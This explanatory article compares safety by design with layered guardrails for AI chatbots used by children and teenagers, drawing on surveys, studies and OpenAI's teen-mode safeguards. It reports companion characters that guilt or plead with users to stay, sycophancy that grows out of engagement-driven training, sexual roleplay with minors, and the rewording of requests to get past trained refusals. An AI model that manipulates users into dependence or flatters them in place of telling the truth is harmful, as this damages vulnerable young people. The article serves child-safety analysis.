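# Safety by Design and Layered Guardrails in AI Products Built for Engagement

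## What the two approaches are and where each acts

Safety by design and layered guardrails are two approaches to protecting the people who use AI chatbots, above all children and people in distress. A company that practises safety by design builds its product so that a given hazard is absent or small from the start. A company that relies on layered guardrails adds several safeguards, such as filters, age checks and alerts to parents, to a product that would be hazardous without them, so that one safeguard may catch what another misses. People disagree most about the two approaches when a product's maker also wants users to stay long and come back often.

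Suppose a fifteen-year-old opens ChatGPT for help with a history essay and an hour later is telling it about having no friends. If OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, knows or suspects the user's age, the account runs in a teen mode that the company launched in August 2026. The mode "is not a separate app or model", according to the *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* by the Youth AI Safety Institute, an arm of the US child-advocacy group Common Sense Media. OpenAI adds settings, instructions to the model, interface features and classifiers (models that sort messages or users into categories, such as "possible self-harm") to the chatbot that adults use. One camp considers this a reasonable way to adapt a general product for a young user, while the other thinks the teenager should have been using a product that was built differently.

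### Who uses these products

Most American children of school age have tried a chatbot. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), a survey of 1,204 children aged 9 to 17, found that 67% had, including 58% of those aged 9 to 12 and 77% of those aged 16 and 17. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (October 2026) reports another Common Sense Media survey, which asked about free time. It found that 36% of nine-year-olds had used a chatbot, and that 73% of children had by age 13, the official minimum age on the most popular chatbots. Among teenagers, 47% used one at least weekly.

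Among children who use AI of any kind, 37% told Common Sense Media that they had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) found that 19.2% of survey respondents aged 12 to 21, equivalent to about 8.2 million people nationally, had asked a chatbot for mental health advice. Of those, 91.7% called the advice at least somewhat helpful, and 63.3% had told nobody about it.

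Estimates of how many young people use AI for companionship vary widely with the question asked. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *Social AI Companions* reports that 72% of teenagers have tried an AI companion and 52% use one regularly, while Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, cite surveys in which 16% of teenagers used chatbots for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice. The JED Foundation, a US mental health charity, collected data from more than 5,500 students at schools in its own programmes, and said in an early summary that more than one in ten talked to AI for companionship. OPB's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) later gave a figure of nearly two-thirds, but this counted students who used chatbots for schoolwork and also used them either as companions or when stressed, lonely, anxious or overwhelmed.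 A 15-year-old in Texas told the reporter that he had repeatedly asked ChatGPT whether a chemistry test would ruin his grades. He would presumably count towards the larger figure, though it would be odd to call the chatbot his companion.

### What "built for engagement" means

Engagement is how much and how often people use a product, which a company may measure by the length of conversations or the number of return visits. Retention is the share of users who come back after a set number of days. Engagement optimisation means training, selecting or designing a product to raise its engagement measures. Heavy use alone doesn't show that a product was optimised for engagement. For example, only 11% of the teenagers who use AI told Common Sense Media that they enjoy it "a lot", and the Youth AI Safety Institute suggests that many treat it like a search engine or a word processor.

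A companion chatbot offers people a continuing relationship, with the chatbot as a friend, partner or character. eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, counted more than 100 by early 2025. Many are free to start, and some sell sexually explicit conversation or "exclusive" features to subscribers, so a user's attachment can directly generate revenue. The Youth AI Safety Institute says that makers design these apps to create attachment and dependency.

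Companies sell general assistants, such as ChatGPT, to help people with tasks. OpenAI claims more than a billion weekly users and gains when they return, which a warm manner or a memory of earlier chats may encourage. But a user who gets an answer in two minutes and leaves is also a satisfied customer. A social platform's chatbot, such as Meta AI inside Instagram, belongs to a business that earns mostly from advertising. That business gains from the time users spend on the platform, whether on friends, videos or the chatbot. The chatbot also reaches people who never looked for one.

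### Where a maker can act

The earliest chances to reduce a hazard come before anyone uses the chatbot. The developer chooses the training data, and leaving out material such as sexual roleplay or detailed advice on fasting gives the model less of it to reproduce. The developer also chooses the training objective, meaning what to reward. Developers often use a reward model to score replies and train the chatbot to produce high-scoring ones. They may also choose between versions of the chatbot with an A/B test, which gives different versions to randomly chosen groups of users. If users' approval feeds into the scores, training can favour sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter and agree with the user at the expense of truth or the user's good.

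Next the maker chooses a persona and features, such as a name, a voice, a memory, and perhaps the ability to play a boyfriend. For users under 18, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) rules out romantic language and any suggestion that the chatbot has feelings. These choices can differ considerably between rival products. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of research on human-like chatbots, concludes that manipulation in companion apps is a design choice, citing a study of such apps that found no manipulative patterns in one of them, Flourish.

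The maker also decides who can use the product. It can ask for a date of birth, require proof of age, or use age prediction, which estimates from account data and behaviour whether a user is a minor. OpenAI's age prediction uses signals including account age, hours of activity and topics of conversation.

During a conversation, filters can check what the user types and what the model is about to send. *CR4T* (2026), a paper on protecting adolescents, says that usually a classifier compares the text with fixed categories of harm, and a match triggers a block or a refusal. The paper proposes rewriting the risky reply instead. Alerts and parental controls involve other people. Parents who link their account to a teenager's can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, turn off its memory, and be notified if OpenAI's systems detect acute distress, according to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches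 'ChatGPT for Teens' With New Youth Safety Protections* (2026).

The last point comes after someone has been harmed, when the company can take down an image or a character, answer the family, or correct the model. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 child-related AI incidents, recommends rapid response channels for victims and guardians, along with strong restrictions upstream and detection downstream. The study also describes how control is split between companies that develop the underlying models and companies that put them into products children use. A small firm that builds a companion app on someone else's model chooses the persona, the age check and the alerts, but it inherits the training data and most of the training objective.

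Researchers have proposed protections at many of these points but tested few of them. *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)* (Saha, Yu and Wang, 2026) reviewed 100 studies of young people and AI and recorded whether the researchers had proposed, built or evaluated each countermeasure. For most risks, countermeasures had only been proposed. The existing evaluations often measured a component's technical performance, which doesn't show whether it made children safer.

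### The switch-off test

A safeguard is a guardrail if the hazard would still be there after someone switched the safeguard off. A product is safe by design with respect to a hazard if its makers left that hazard out or kept it small, so there is nothing to switch off. A product can be safe by design with respect to one hazard but not another. For example, a chatbot with no capacity for romantic roleplay may still give dreadful advice about dieting.

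A filter that blocks instructions for self-harm is plainly a guardrail, but a refusal trained into the model is harder to classify. *CR4T* uses the word guardrail for external layers that leave the model's parameters (the numbers that training sets) unchanged, which excludes trained refusals. Under the switch-off test, a trained refusal is a guardrail, because a model that has learned how to make a poison and then learned to refuse to explain it still has that knowledge, and a user who finds a wording that gets around the refusal can obtain it. Similarly, if a developer rewards a flattering manner at one stage of training and penalises it at a later stage, the penalty is a guardrail. A developer who never rewarded flattery has less of it to suppress.

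ChatGPT's teen mode suggests a break after 90 minutes of use within three hours. This reminder is a guardrail because it doesn't change what makes the conversation hard to leave. Removing whatever makes it hard to leave, such as a character that pleads with the user to stay, would be a design change.

An age check is also a guardrail, even if it works perfectly, because it doesn't make the product any less hazardous to a thirteen-year-old. A child who gets past it by entering a false birthday is exposed to the full hazard.

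Whether a separate product for children is safe by design depends on how it is built. If its makers trained a model for children and gave it no romantic persona or open-ended companionship, those hazards would be absent even without filters. If the product is the adult model with a new icon and stricter settings, the hazards return as soon as those settings are removed. Even a purpose-built product protects only the children who use it. A child who goes back to the adult version depends on whatever check its maker uses to keep children out.

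Most products mix the two approaches, which are the ends of a range. For example, a maker can leave memory out altogether, ship it switched off, ship it switched on with an off switch for parents, or keep it on for everyone and scan what it stores. No sharp point in that range separates design from guardrails, but a feature that is off by default differs in practice from one that doesn't exist, because somebody can turn it on.

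The industry doesn't use the terms according to this distinction either. OpenAI writes of both its "safety-by-design" and its "multi-layered approach" to protecting teenagers in its profile on Better Internet for Kids, a European Union website. eSafety urges companies to adopt Safety by Design, which it defines as embedding safety at every stage rather than adding it as an afterthought. Because this is a standard for how a company works, a company might meet it with filters planned from the first day, though those filters would still be guardrails by the switch-off test.

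### Harm from one reply and harm that builds up

Some harms are contained in a single reply, and anyone who read only that reply could recognize them. When the Youth AI Safety Institute tested companion apps, for example, the apps produced graphic sexual roleplay and instructions for obtaining drugs and making unsafe materials.

Other harms build up over a relationship. A user may become dependent or isolated, or fall into despair that the chatbot's replies keep reinforcing. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the mother of fourteen-year-old Sewell Setzer III alleges that her son grew deeply attached to a character on the companion platform Character.AI and withdrew from his offline life before he died by suicide. Nguyen and colleagues point out that one supportive reply may be appropriate, while a long run of replies that encourage someone to withdraw from other people can deepen a harmful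 dependence. Most safety tests score replies one at a time, so they are liable to miss this pattern.

Nguyen and colleagues distinguish three things that people often confuse. Emotional reliance is the extent to which someone turns to an AI for emotional support, and it need not be bad. It becomes overreliance when it grows more intense, compulsive, exclusive or damaging to the person's autonomy. Relational harm is any bad consequence that follows. They looked for signs of each in 114 conversations donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika, another companion app. At least one behaviour linked to overreliance appeared in 63.2% of the conversations, but in only 9.8% of the users' messages, and harm was visible in 10.5% of conversations. The donors were all adult volunteers, and many of their histories were short. Among donors in the wider pool from which the conversations came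 whose files had usable timestamps, the median history covered about a tenth of a day. The data are therefore weak evidence about teenagers or about harm that takes months to develop.

A filter that checks one message at a time will find nothing wrong with an affectionate sentence, so a guardrail against slow harm has to check the conversation history. *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (2025), which draws on the views of parents and experts, suggests detecting unhealthy dependence from patterns of frequency and tone as well as from keywords. Few such tools exist so far. *CompanionSafe* (2026) notes that guard models, the classifiers that screen a chatbot's messages, seldom cover the broad range of relational harms. A maker can also address slow harm earlier, through the design of the chatbot's persona and features.

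Wherever the maker acts, success is hard to define. When people rely on AI for facts, accepting a wrong answer is a clear sign of overreliance. Nguyen and colleagues see no equivalent for comfort, because nobody can say how much comfort from a machine is too much. It is also hard to separate cause from effect. In the JED data, students who turned to AI in emotional distress were more likely to report past suicidal thoughts and attempts. But Kayla Anderson, who leads JED's research, told the US public radio network NPR, in an article republished by OPB, that AI use might be making students worse or might simply attract those who were already struggling. Distinguishing between these explanations would take studies that follow the same adolescents over time, and *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* describes such evidence as still limited.

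## The case for building safety in from the start

Harm can build up over months without any single message triggering a filter. Many people who work on child safety conclude that makers have to address such harm while they are still deciding what a chatbot is for and how it should behave.

Julie Inman Grant, Australia's eSafety Commissioner, has promoted this approach since 2018, when her office began consulting technology companies about it. eSafety's *Safety by Design* has three principles. The first is that companies should take responsibility for safety, so that the burden never falls solely on users. This includes assessing risks before launch and working to "engineer out potential misuse". The second is that companies should give users control over their own safety, with the most protective settings on by default. The third is that companies should publish what they do about safety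 and how well it works.

The voluntary *Children & AI Design Code* (2025) from 5Rights, a British charity for children's rights online, tells a team to write down what it wants an AI system to do before gathering any data, to ask whether a simpler technology would do the job, and to change or abandon the project if the risk to children is too high. For example, a company should not build a generator of synthetic pornography if it can't keep children out of it. The code also lists "capture" as a risk, which covers both techniques for holding a child's attention and relationships with chatbots that may interfere with learning to form relationships with people.

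Common Sense Media advises against anyone under 18 using AI companions. It objected to Google's Gemini for children partly because Google had added safety features to an adult product. UNICEF's *When AI becomes a friend* urges regulators to prevent harm rather than react to it.

An earlier, narrower effort came in April 2024, when Thorn, a US group that fights child sexual abuse, and All Tech Is Human, a non-profit, announced safety-by-design principles for generative AI. Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and several other companies signed up and promised to publish their progress. A model that has learned from adult pornography and ordinary pictures of children can combine the two to produce sexual images of children, so the signatories committed to addressing the risk of having both in the same training data. A model trained without that combination is less able to produce such images, which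 leaves less for a filter to block later.

### Removing a hazard and guarding against it

The same reasoning has a long history in chemical engineering. In 1974 an explosion at a plant in Flixborough, England, killed 28 people after a temporary pipe broke and released tonnes of hot cyclohexane, a flammable liquid. The plant held so much of it because the process converted only a small fraction on each pass and recycled the rest. Trevor Kletz, a safety adviser at the chemical company ICI, summed up the lesson in the title of a lecture, "What you don't have, can't leak." He argued that engineers should look for a process that needs less of a dangerous liquid before they add alarms and valves to control a large stock of it.

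Chemical engineers now usually condense Kletz's advice into four verbs: minimise, substitute, moderate and simplify. They call the result "inherently safer" design, rather than "inherently safe", because no plant is free of hazards. Engineers still fit alarms and valves for the hazards they can't remove.

Workplace safety agencies teach a related idea, the hierarchy of controls, which ranks five kinds of protection from most to least reliable. The ranking applies fairly easily to chatbots.

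| Rank | In a workshop that uses a toxic solvent | In a chatbot that children use |
|---|---|---|
| Elimination | Change the process so that it needs no solvent | Leave out the romantic character |
| Substitution | Use a water-based cleaner | Offer a homework tutor in place of an open-ended friend |
| Engineering controls | Fit an extractor hood | Filter messages, check ages, end long sessions automatically |
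| Administrative controls | Train staff and post warnings | Suggest breaks, alert parents, remind users that the character is software |
| Protective equipment | Issue respirators | Teach children to doubt what a chatbot tells them |

Controls that rank higher depend less on things going right every day. An extractor hood needs maintenance, someone has to read a warning, and someone has to wear a respirator for the whole shift, but if a solvent isn't in the building, nobody has to do anything to control it. Seatbelts and airbags, which Inman Grant holds up as models of safe design, rank fairly low because they protect people during a crash without making the crash less likely.

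The hierarchy shows a designer what to try first, but not how much any particular measure will achieve. Substitution can also introduce a new hazard. Refrigerator makers replaced toxic ammonia with chlorofluorocarbons, which were much safer in a kitchen but turned out to deplete the ozone layer. Similarly, a company that takes an AI companion away from a lonely teenager should at least consider what the teenager will use instead.

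### Harm in the relationship

Supporters of safety by design say that much of the harm from companion chatbots comes from the user's relationship with the chatbot, so even a good filter for harmful sentences would leave much of it in place.

Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, studied how teenagers describe these relationships on Reddit. They searched 895,600 posts from 260 communities for terms linked to attachment, distress and overuse, then used a language model to identify posts probably written by 13- to 17-year-olds. They drew 17,053 quotations from 3,930 of these posts and sorted them into 53 topics, using software and their own reading.

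Many of the posts were about comfort. One user found it less awkward to try out different pronouns with a chatbot than with a person, and another practised romantic conversations before telling a crush about their feelings. Other users were giving up sleep, schoolwork and friends. One had a panic attack after waking up to find the site down.

One user's character acted upset whenever the user mentioned going away for a while. Another user felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot. This user already knew the chatbot wasn't real, so the common guardrail of reminding users that a character is only software may not prevent this kind of guilt.

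Some of the posts describe harm that a filter could catch, such as a character continuing to use sexual language after the user had said they were underage. The study can't show how common any of this is, because the researchers searched for posts about overreliance, nobody verified the users' ages, and people who write about their chatbot on Reddit may be unusual. It also can't show that the chatbots caused the problems. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) finds little evidence from any source that particular design features cause such harm across the population.

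*Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* reports interviews with 26 parents and specialists in developmental psychology, who read excerpts from conversations that 11 people aged 13 to 21 had held with characters on Character.AI. Parents tended to react to a single event, such as a mention of suicide or a flirtatious line, while the specialists wanted to know how often it happened, how long it went on and whether it was crowding out friends. Both groups judged the same kind of line differently depending on who was leading the conversation and how old the character seemed to be. A crush between two fourteen-year-olds worried them much less than a 23-year-old character courting a teenager.

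The researchers concluded that keyword filters would miss dangerous exchanges worded innocently and block others that were fine for the user's age. They were equally doubtful about blanket bans. Twelve participants would accept some romantic role-play for minors under conditions such as mild content and a suitable character, while six would accept none. Participants strongly agreed that sexually explicit role-play was wrong for all minors.

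The interview study recommends layered safeguards. Namvarpour and colleagues propose, but have not yet tested, a "companion harness", a layer of software around the model that would manage its memory, check its replies and enforce limits. Neither study concludes that makers should remove the relationship. Both are better evidence for where the harm lies than for the remedy that supporters of safety by design usually prefer.

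### Features that somebody chose

Namvarpour and colleagues give three reasons a chatbot seems to care about its user: its replies fit what the user has just said, its memory gives the two of them a shared past, and its stable personality makes it seem like someone with a point of view. A maker can strengthen or weaken each of these. The choice is hard because, as Hayes, a researcher on young people and AI, argues in a policy briefing, the features that make chatbots appealing are also the riskiest for young users. Makers of ordinary assistants face the same choice, as eSafety's *Talking to machines*, a 2026 survey report, notes that assistants and companions increasingly share features such as memory and personalisation.

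Ani shows how deliberate such a choice can be. Elon Musk's company xAI launched this animated character in July 2025 for paying subscribers to its chatbot, Grok. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* later reported that Grok's website was exposing the hidden instructions for Ani and other characters. A copy posted on a blog as *xAI Ani System Prompt* describes Ani as the user's "CRAZY IN LOVE girlfriend" in a codependent relationship and adds, "You are EXTREMELY JEALOUS." The exact wording depends on that copy being accurate, but MediaPost's *xAI's Chatbot 'Companions' Raise Safety, Moderation Concerns*, published the week of the launch, also called Ani "possessive" and cited xAI's instructions.

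If the copy is accurate, Ani was jealous because someone wrote her that way, not because of an accident of training or a gap in a filter. The commercial setting suggests a motive but doesn't prove one. The Washington Post's *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users* reported that Musk championed a new measure at xAI called "user active seconds", which tracked how long people spent with the product. Common Sense Media (2026) found in January that Grok's companions offered explicit erotic role-play with game-like mechanics.

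Someone who favours guardrails might put an age check in front of Ani and suggest a break after an hour, while a supporter of safety by design would delete the line about jealousy, for adults as well as children.

### What removal can and can't do

A feature that was never built can't malfunction, and users can't produce it with clever wording. When the feature is a piece of software, such as an animated body, an affection score or a store of memories, this is the strongest part of the case for building safety in from the start.

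A language model's abilities are harder to remove than its instructions. If developers delete the instruction to be jealous, a model trained on thousands of love stories can still play a jealous girlfriend for anyone who asks, and it may do so unasked. One user in the Reddit study set up a character as a parent, but the chatbot kept turning the relationship sexual.

A developer would have to change the training data or objective to remove the tendency itself. That costs far more than editing a persona, and a small firm that builds its app on another company's model can't do it alone. Kletz's slogan holds for chatbots too, but a chatbot maker can apply it to less of its product than a chemical engineer can to a plant.

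### The cost of fixing it later

Engineers usually prefer to make changes early because redrawing a plan costs less than rebuilding a plant. With companion chatbots, late changes also hurt users. In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o from the standard menu. Users who had grown attached to GPT-4o's personality protested, and the company restored the model for paying customers. Some of the Reddit users in Namvarpour and colleagues' study described a model update as a breakup or a death. Another wrote that an app had helped them manage their mental health until it shut them out for being a minor.

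Once people are attached to an AI product, a safety fix can distress them. The maker then has to choose between leaving a hazard in place and taking away something users rely on. A maker that never encouraged the attachment avoids that choice or faces a milder form of it.

Companies that postpone the work may also be left with only blunt options, such as removing a feature or leaving a market. In October 2025 Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, sent formal questions to four companion services: Character.AI, Nomi, Chai and Chub AI. It reported in March 2026 that none of them had robust age checks, that three did not direct users to crisis support when they detected self-harm, and that Nomi and Chub AI had no dedicated safety staff. After receiving the questions, Character.AI removed the chat function from its version for under-18s, and Chub AI withdrew from Australia. Teenagers who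 had used the chatbots harmlessly lost access too.

### What a chatbot designed for children would contain

Supporters of safety by design have made many separate recommendations, which together describe a product quite unlike a companion app.

A product with safety built in from the start would do tasks that have an end, such as explaining fractions or practising French. Some of these might not need a language model. 5Rights tells teams to consider older, simpler kinds of AI, and a quiz with fixed answers can't drift into romantic conversation. But children will confide even in an AI French tutor if nobody else is awake to talk to, so the maker still has to decide how it should respond. The specialists in *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* suggested responding with empathy, then encouraging the child to talk to a trusted adult or, in more serious cases, offering a hotline or a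 direct chat with a human professional.

The chatbot would have no romantic persona and would not claim to have feelings. Namvarpour and colleagues say a companion should never express jealousy, neediness or distress when a user leaves, or imply that the user is responsible for its needs. The chatbot could still be warm. One participant in the interview study praised Microsoft's Copilot for showing emotional intelligence while keeping "a layer of distance". Leaving out romance is an easy decision in a product for nine-year-olds but a closer call for sixteen-year-olds, since most of the participants who took a position saw some value in mild romantic role-play as practice.

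A children's product designed for safety would answer a question and then stop. Many chatbots finish an answer with another question or an offer of further help, which gives the user a reason to stay. The instructions for Grok's conspiracy-theorist character, which 404 Media published, told it to keep the user engaged by asking follow-up questions when appropriate. The children's product would also have its memory off, or at least easy for the child to inspect and delete, so that leaving wouldn't feel like abandoning a friend who remembers everything.

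The chatbot would draw on content approved by qualified people when discussing dangerous subjects, such as self-harm or dieting. 5Rights gives the example of an app for football coaches, whose makers ask experts to check the normal ranges for different groups of children so that it doesn't recommend training that is too harsh for young children. Approved content can be dull and may not fit the question, but it gives the chatbot fewer chances to invent dangerous advice, such as a fasting plan.

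The most ambitious change is to the training objective. The developer could reward replies that help the child finish the task, stay truthful when the child wants a different answer, and let the child end the conversation, rather than replies that please users or keep them talking. Namvarpour and colleagues point to research in which training a model to be warmer made it more sycophantic and less reliable, and they recommend testing warmth together with truthfulness, disagreement and healthy exit. This is harder than it sounds because a company can count minutes of use immediately but may wait months to find out whether a child has learned anything. But changing the objective affects the model's own habits, which can't be done by changing the persona or the menus.

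A maker could imitate many of the protections on this list by giving an adult model a page of instructions, but most of these versions would be guardrails under the switch-off test.

### A vague label and limited foresight

People who call for chatbots built "from the ground up" seldom say whether they mean a new app, a new round of training or a new model, and the costs of these differ enormously. A model trained only on text suitable for children might also be too weak to help with a history essay.

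The official definitions don't settle the matter, because they allow guardrails. eSafety's recommended steps include moderation and reporting tools. The Educator's *AI assistants now used by 4 in 5 Australian children* lists what Inman Grant wants Safety by Design to mean for AI, and the first item is to embed strong safeguards into services.

With a definition this broad, nearly every maker can claim the label. Meta signed the Thorn principles in 2024. The following year, as *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* recounts, Reuters reported that Meta's internal guidelines allowed its chatbots to engage children in romantic or sensual conversations. The Thorn principles covered sexual abuse material, so Meta's guidelines didn't necessarily break them, but a parent who saw the words "safety by design" would probably have expected more. Detailed standards are harder to meet. 5Rights' *The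 Age Appropriate Design Code can protect children from AI harms* reports that the British data protection regulator has not confirmed any service as compliant with all 15 standards of its design code for children.

A company could make the narrower claim that its product passes the switch-off test for a named hazard, and let outside testers check it. Few products would pass for every hazard, but buyers and regulators would learn which hazards the design had dealt with.

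A different objection is that designers can't predict a new product's effects. Howell (2026), in *Is “Safety by Design” Ever Feasible in an Uncertain World?*, argues that makers and users discover these effects together, and that effective regulation has always come from learning by doing. The first playgrounds, for example, had no safety matting. Some protections also backfire. Children who learned to play in very safe playgrounds, for instance, became overconfident elsewhere. Howell adds that if a product harms one identifiable group, strict prohibitions for that group make more sense than redesigning the product for everybody.

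Howell was writing about social media, but the argument also applies to chatbots and is a good answer to anyone who promises to eliminate every harm before launch. It is much weaker for already known hazards. Once playground builders had learned about matting, they could include it in the next playground from the start. Likewise, the maker of a new companion app in 2026 doesn't need foresight to know that a character shouldn't plead with teenagers to stay. Prohibiting something for one group also requires the company to identify that group's members, which means relying on age checks again, despite their errors.

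Harms are harder to foresee when users find their own purposes for a product. In eSafety's 2026 survey of 1,950 Australian children aged 10 to 17, about 78% had used an AI assistant and only 8% an AI companion. Yet The Educator reports that 54% of those who had used either said they used AI for social or personal reasons, and 20% had asked it about their mental health. If a country removed every companion app from children's phones, most of these conversations would continue in products designed for something else.

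## The case for layered guardrails

Children confide in general assistants as well as companion apps, so general assistants need to be safe for them too. Google, with Gemini for children, and OpenAI, with ChatGPT for Teens, add protections for young users to a model that serves everybody. OpenAI has explained its reasons for this approach in some detail.

One reason to prefer layered guardrails to a ban is that teenagers benefit from access. OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) reports that nearly nine in ten teenagers on ChatGPT use it in a given week for learning, information, skill-building or productivity. It compares keeping them away until adulthood to asking an earlier generation to avoid the internet until they turned 18. The figure doesn't separate safe users from those at risk, since it includes teenagers who use ChatGPT for schoolwork and also talk to it about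 despair. But it suggests that a ban would interrupt a lot of ordinary schoolwork.

A shared model also lets teenagers benefit from safety work done for everyone. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model in September, reports that Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on all six of OpenAI's tests of behaviour towards under-18s. Astra also refused 98.3% of the time when given prompts written to trick it into helping with severe violence, compared with 48.3% for Sol. This comparison favours Astra because OpenAI designed the prompts to defeat earlier models. Still, the maker of a separate children's model would have to repeat this work or fall behind.

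Supporters of layered guardrails also value how quickly they can be updated. A dangerous online challenge that no designer could have planned for can spread among teenagers within a week. Some classifiers take their rules as written text, so a company can respond by editing that text. OpenAI publishes teen-safety policies in this form for other developers, which helps small firms that can't retrain the model they build on.

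Changing the model itself takes longer. In 2025 OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts to improve how ChatGPT responded to distress. By OpenAI's own automated grading, the share of acceptable replies on a set of difficult mental health conversations rose from 27.3% for the 15 August version to 92.6% for the version launched on 3 October. On emotional reliance, it rose from 50.7% to 97.6%. Seven weeks is quick for an improvement of that size, but people in distress were using the August version in the meantime. A company that relies on fixing the model accepts that some users will encounter a problem before it is fixed.

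### Safety, freedom and privacy

In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2025), acknowledged that the company can't give all its users everything it would like to. He described privacy, freedom and the protection of teenagers as conflicting principles.

Altman wants adults to have as much freedom as possible without harming others. He thinks an adult who asks ChatGPT for flirtatious conversation should get it. By default, ChatGPT should not explain how to commit suicide, but it should help an adult write a story in which a character commits suicide. Altman also wants conversations with AI to have the kind of legal protection that conversations with a doctor or lawyer have, with exceptions for the most serious risks.

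For teenagers, OpenAI puts safety ahead of privacy and freedom. Altman said the company would train ChatGPT not to flirt with them, and not to discuss suicide or self-harm with them even in creative writing. If a teenager was thinking about suicide, OpenAI would try to contact the parents, and if it couldn't reach them and harm was imminent, it would contact the authorities.

This ranking has drawbacks for both teenagers and adults. A sixteen-year-old who wants to write a story about a friend's death may lose help that would have done some good. Adults lose some privacy because OpenAI has to estimate everyone's age to find the teenagers, and it may ask for identification. Altman called this a worthwhile tradeoff. A company that built a separate children's product would face many of the same drawbacks if it wanted to keep children out of the adult one.

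### What ChatGPT for Teens is made of

ChatGPT for Teens puts the ranking into practice. OpenAI automatically moves users into it if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if the company's software estimates that they are under 18.

OpenAI sets out the rules for the chatbot's behaviour in the Model Spec, its written standard for its models. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) lists four commitments for users under 18: put their safety first, encourage support from people offline, treat teenagers neither as small children nor as adults, and be open about what to expect. The model should take extra care with subjects such as self-harm, disordered eating and drugs, and with teenagers' requests to keep unsafe behaviour secret. For Astra, OpenAI built these rules into post-training, when a developer shapes the behaviour of a model that has already learned from a large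 body of text.

OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* describes another layer, a "Reduce sensitive content" setting that is on by default. It covers graphic violence, risky viral challenges, sexual or violent roleplay, and material that promotes extreme dieting. Classifiers check text, images and audio in real time, and OpenAI also uses specialised tools to find child sexual abuse material.

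Other parts are meant to influence how teenagers use the product. Study Mode answers a homework question with guiding questions and steps, and a reminder directs teenagers to it when they seem to be looking for a shortcut. Teenagers or their parents can set Study Hours, when Study Mode is on by default. The product also has break reminders, cues that ChatGPT is an AI, and a warning before a teenager uploads a private picture. Teenagers currently see no advertisements, according to OpenAI's *Strong Teen Safety Protections*. This removes one way for the company to earn more from a longer session.

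Parents can add controls and receive alerts only if both they and the teenager agree to link their accounts. WCCB Charlotte's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, promising a more age-appropriate chatbot* reports that OpenAI wants the teen version to be safe "even if you don't use parental controls". The default is not always the most private option, though. One of the controls, "Improve the model for everyone", lets OpenAI use a teenager's conversations to improve its models, and it is on until someone turns it off.

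OpenAI first published scores for its under-18 rules in August 2026. The tests in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) use difficult cases based on real conversations, so they don't show how often ChatGPT fails in ordinary use.

| Subject | Acceptable replies, GPT-5.5 Instant (June) | Acceptable replies, GPT-5.6 Sol (August) |
|---|---|---|
| Age-restricted goods and dangerous activities | 72.5% | 86.5% |
| Sexual content | 96.2% | 97.1% |
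| Eating disorders | 63.5% | 80.8% |
| Emotional reliance | 93.7% | 92.1% |
| Self-harm | 97.7% | 98.7% |
| Gore | 83.2% | 87.2% |

OpenAI reported no statistically significant differences, so even the apparent gain on eating disorders might be partly luck. The newer model still gave an unacceptable reply to about one in five of the deliberately hard cases on that subject, which shows why a company would want more than one layer.

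### Sorting users by age

Most of the teen protections do not help a teenager whose account OpenAI treats as an adult's. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) says the age-prediction model uses account age, hours of activity, topics of conversation, changes in use over time, and the user's stated age. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* notes that the prediction can change, so an account that has had the adult version for months may move to the teen version.

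An adult whom the system misclassifies as a teenager can verify their age through Persona, an outside company that checks a live selfie, an identity document or both, depending on the country. Persona deletes these within seven days and sends OpenAI a date of birth or an age estimate. OpenAI then stops running age prediction on the account.

OpenAI concedes that age prediction "is not perfect". The Decoder and Sherwood News both cite a March 2026 Wall Street Journal report that the system had classed minors as adults about 12% of the time. The Decoder puts the number of underage users at about 100 million a week. If that 12% rate applied to all of them, about 12 million would be getting the adult version, though OpenAI may have improved the system since.

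OpenAI says it uses the teen version of ChatGPT when it isn't confident of a user's age. It could catch more minors by treating more uncertain cases as teenagers, but most users are adults, and more of them would be misclassified. If ChatGPT has 900 million adult users a week, mistaking 1% of them for teenagers would affect nine million people. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults stuck in the teen version who resented having to prove their age.

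The two errors also differ in how likely users are to report them. An adult in teen mode notices that something is missing and complains, but a fourteen-year-old in adult mode has no reason to report it and may have lied about their age to get there. A company that tunes its system in response to complaints will therefore tend to hear about the less dangerous error. Common Sense Media has asked how well OpenAI detects teenagers who are logged out or have given a false age.

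### One message through the layers

Suppose that late on a school night, after an hour of talking about having no friends, the fifteen-year-old with the history essay writes that nobody would notice if they disappeared. The message might express loneliness or be a sign of suicidal thoughts.

If a parent has set quiet hours, the teenager can't use ChatGPT during them, which prevents helpful replies as well as harmful ones. At other times, classifiers check the teenager's messages. In late 2025, OpenAI was sending the parts of conversations that showed acute distress to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. It has since added a safeguard it calls "safety context", which combines warning signs from different conversations, so a remark in an earlier conversation can affect how the system interprets a new message.

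The model then writes a reply, which under the rules for teenagers should encourage the user to talk to a parent, teacher or other trusted person. If the danger seems immediate, the reply should urge them to contact emergency services or a crisis line. A model that misses the hint might instead offer tips on making friends, which would be fine advice for a teenager who wasn't in danger.

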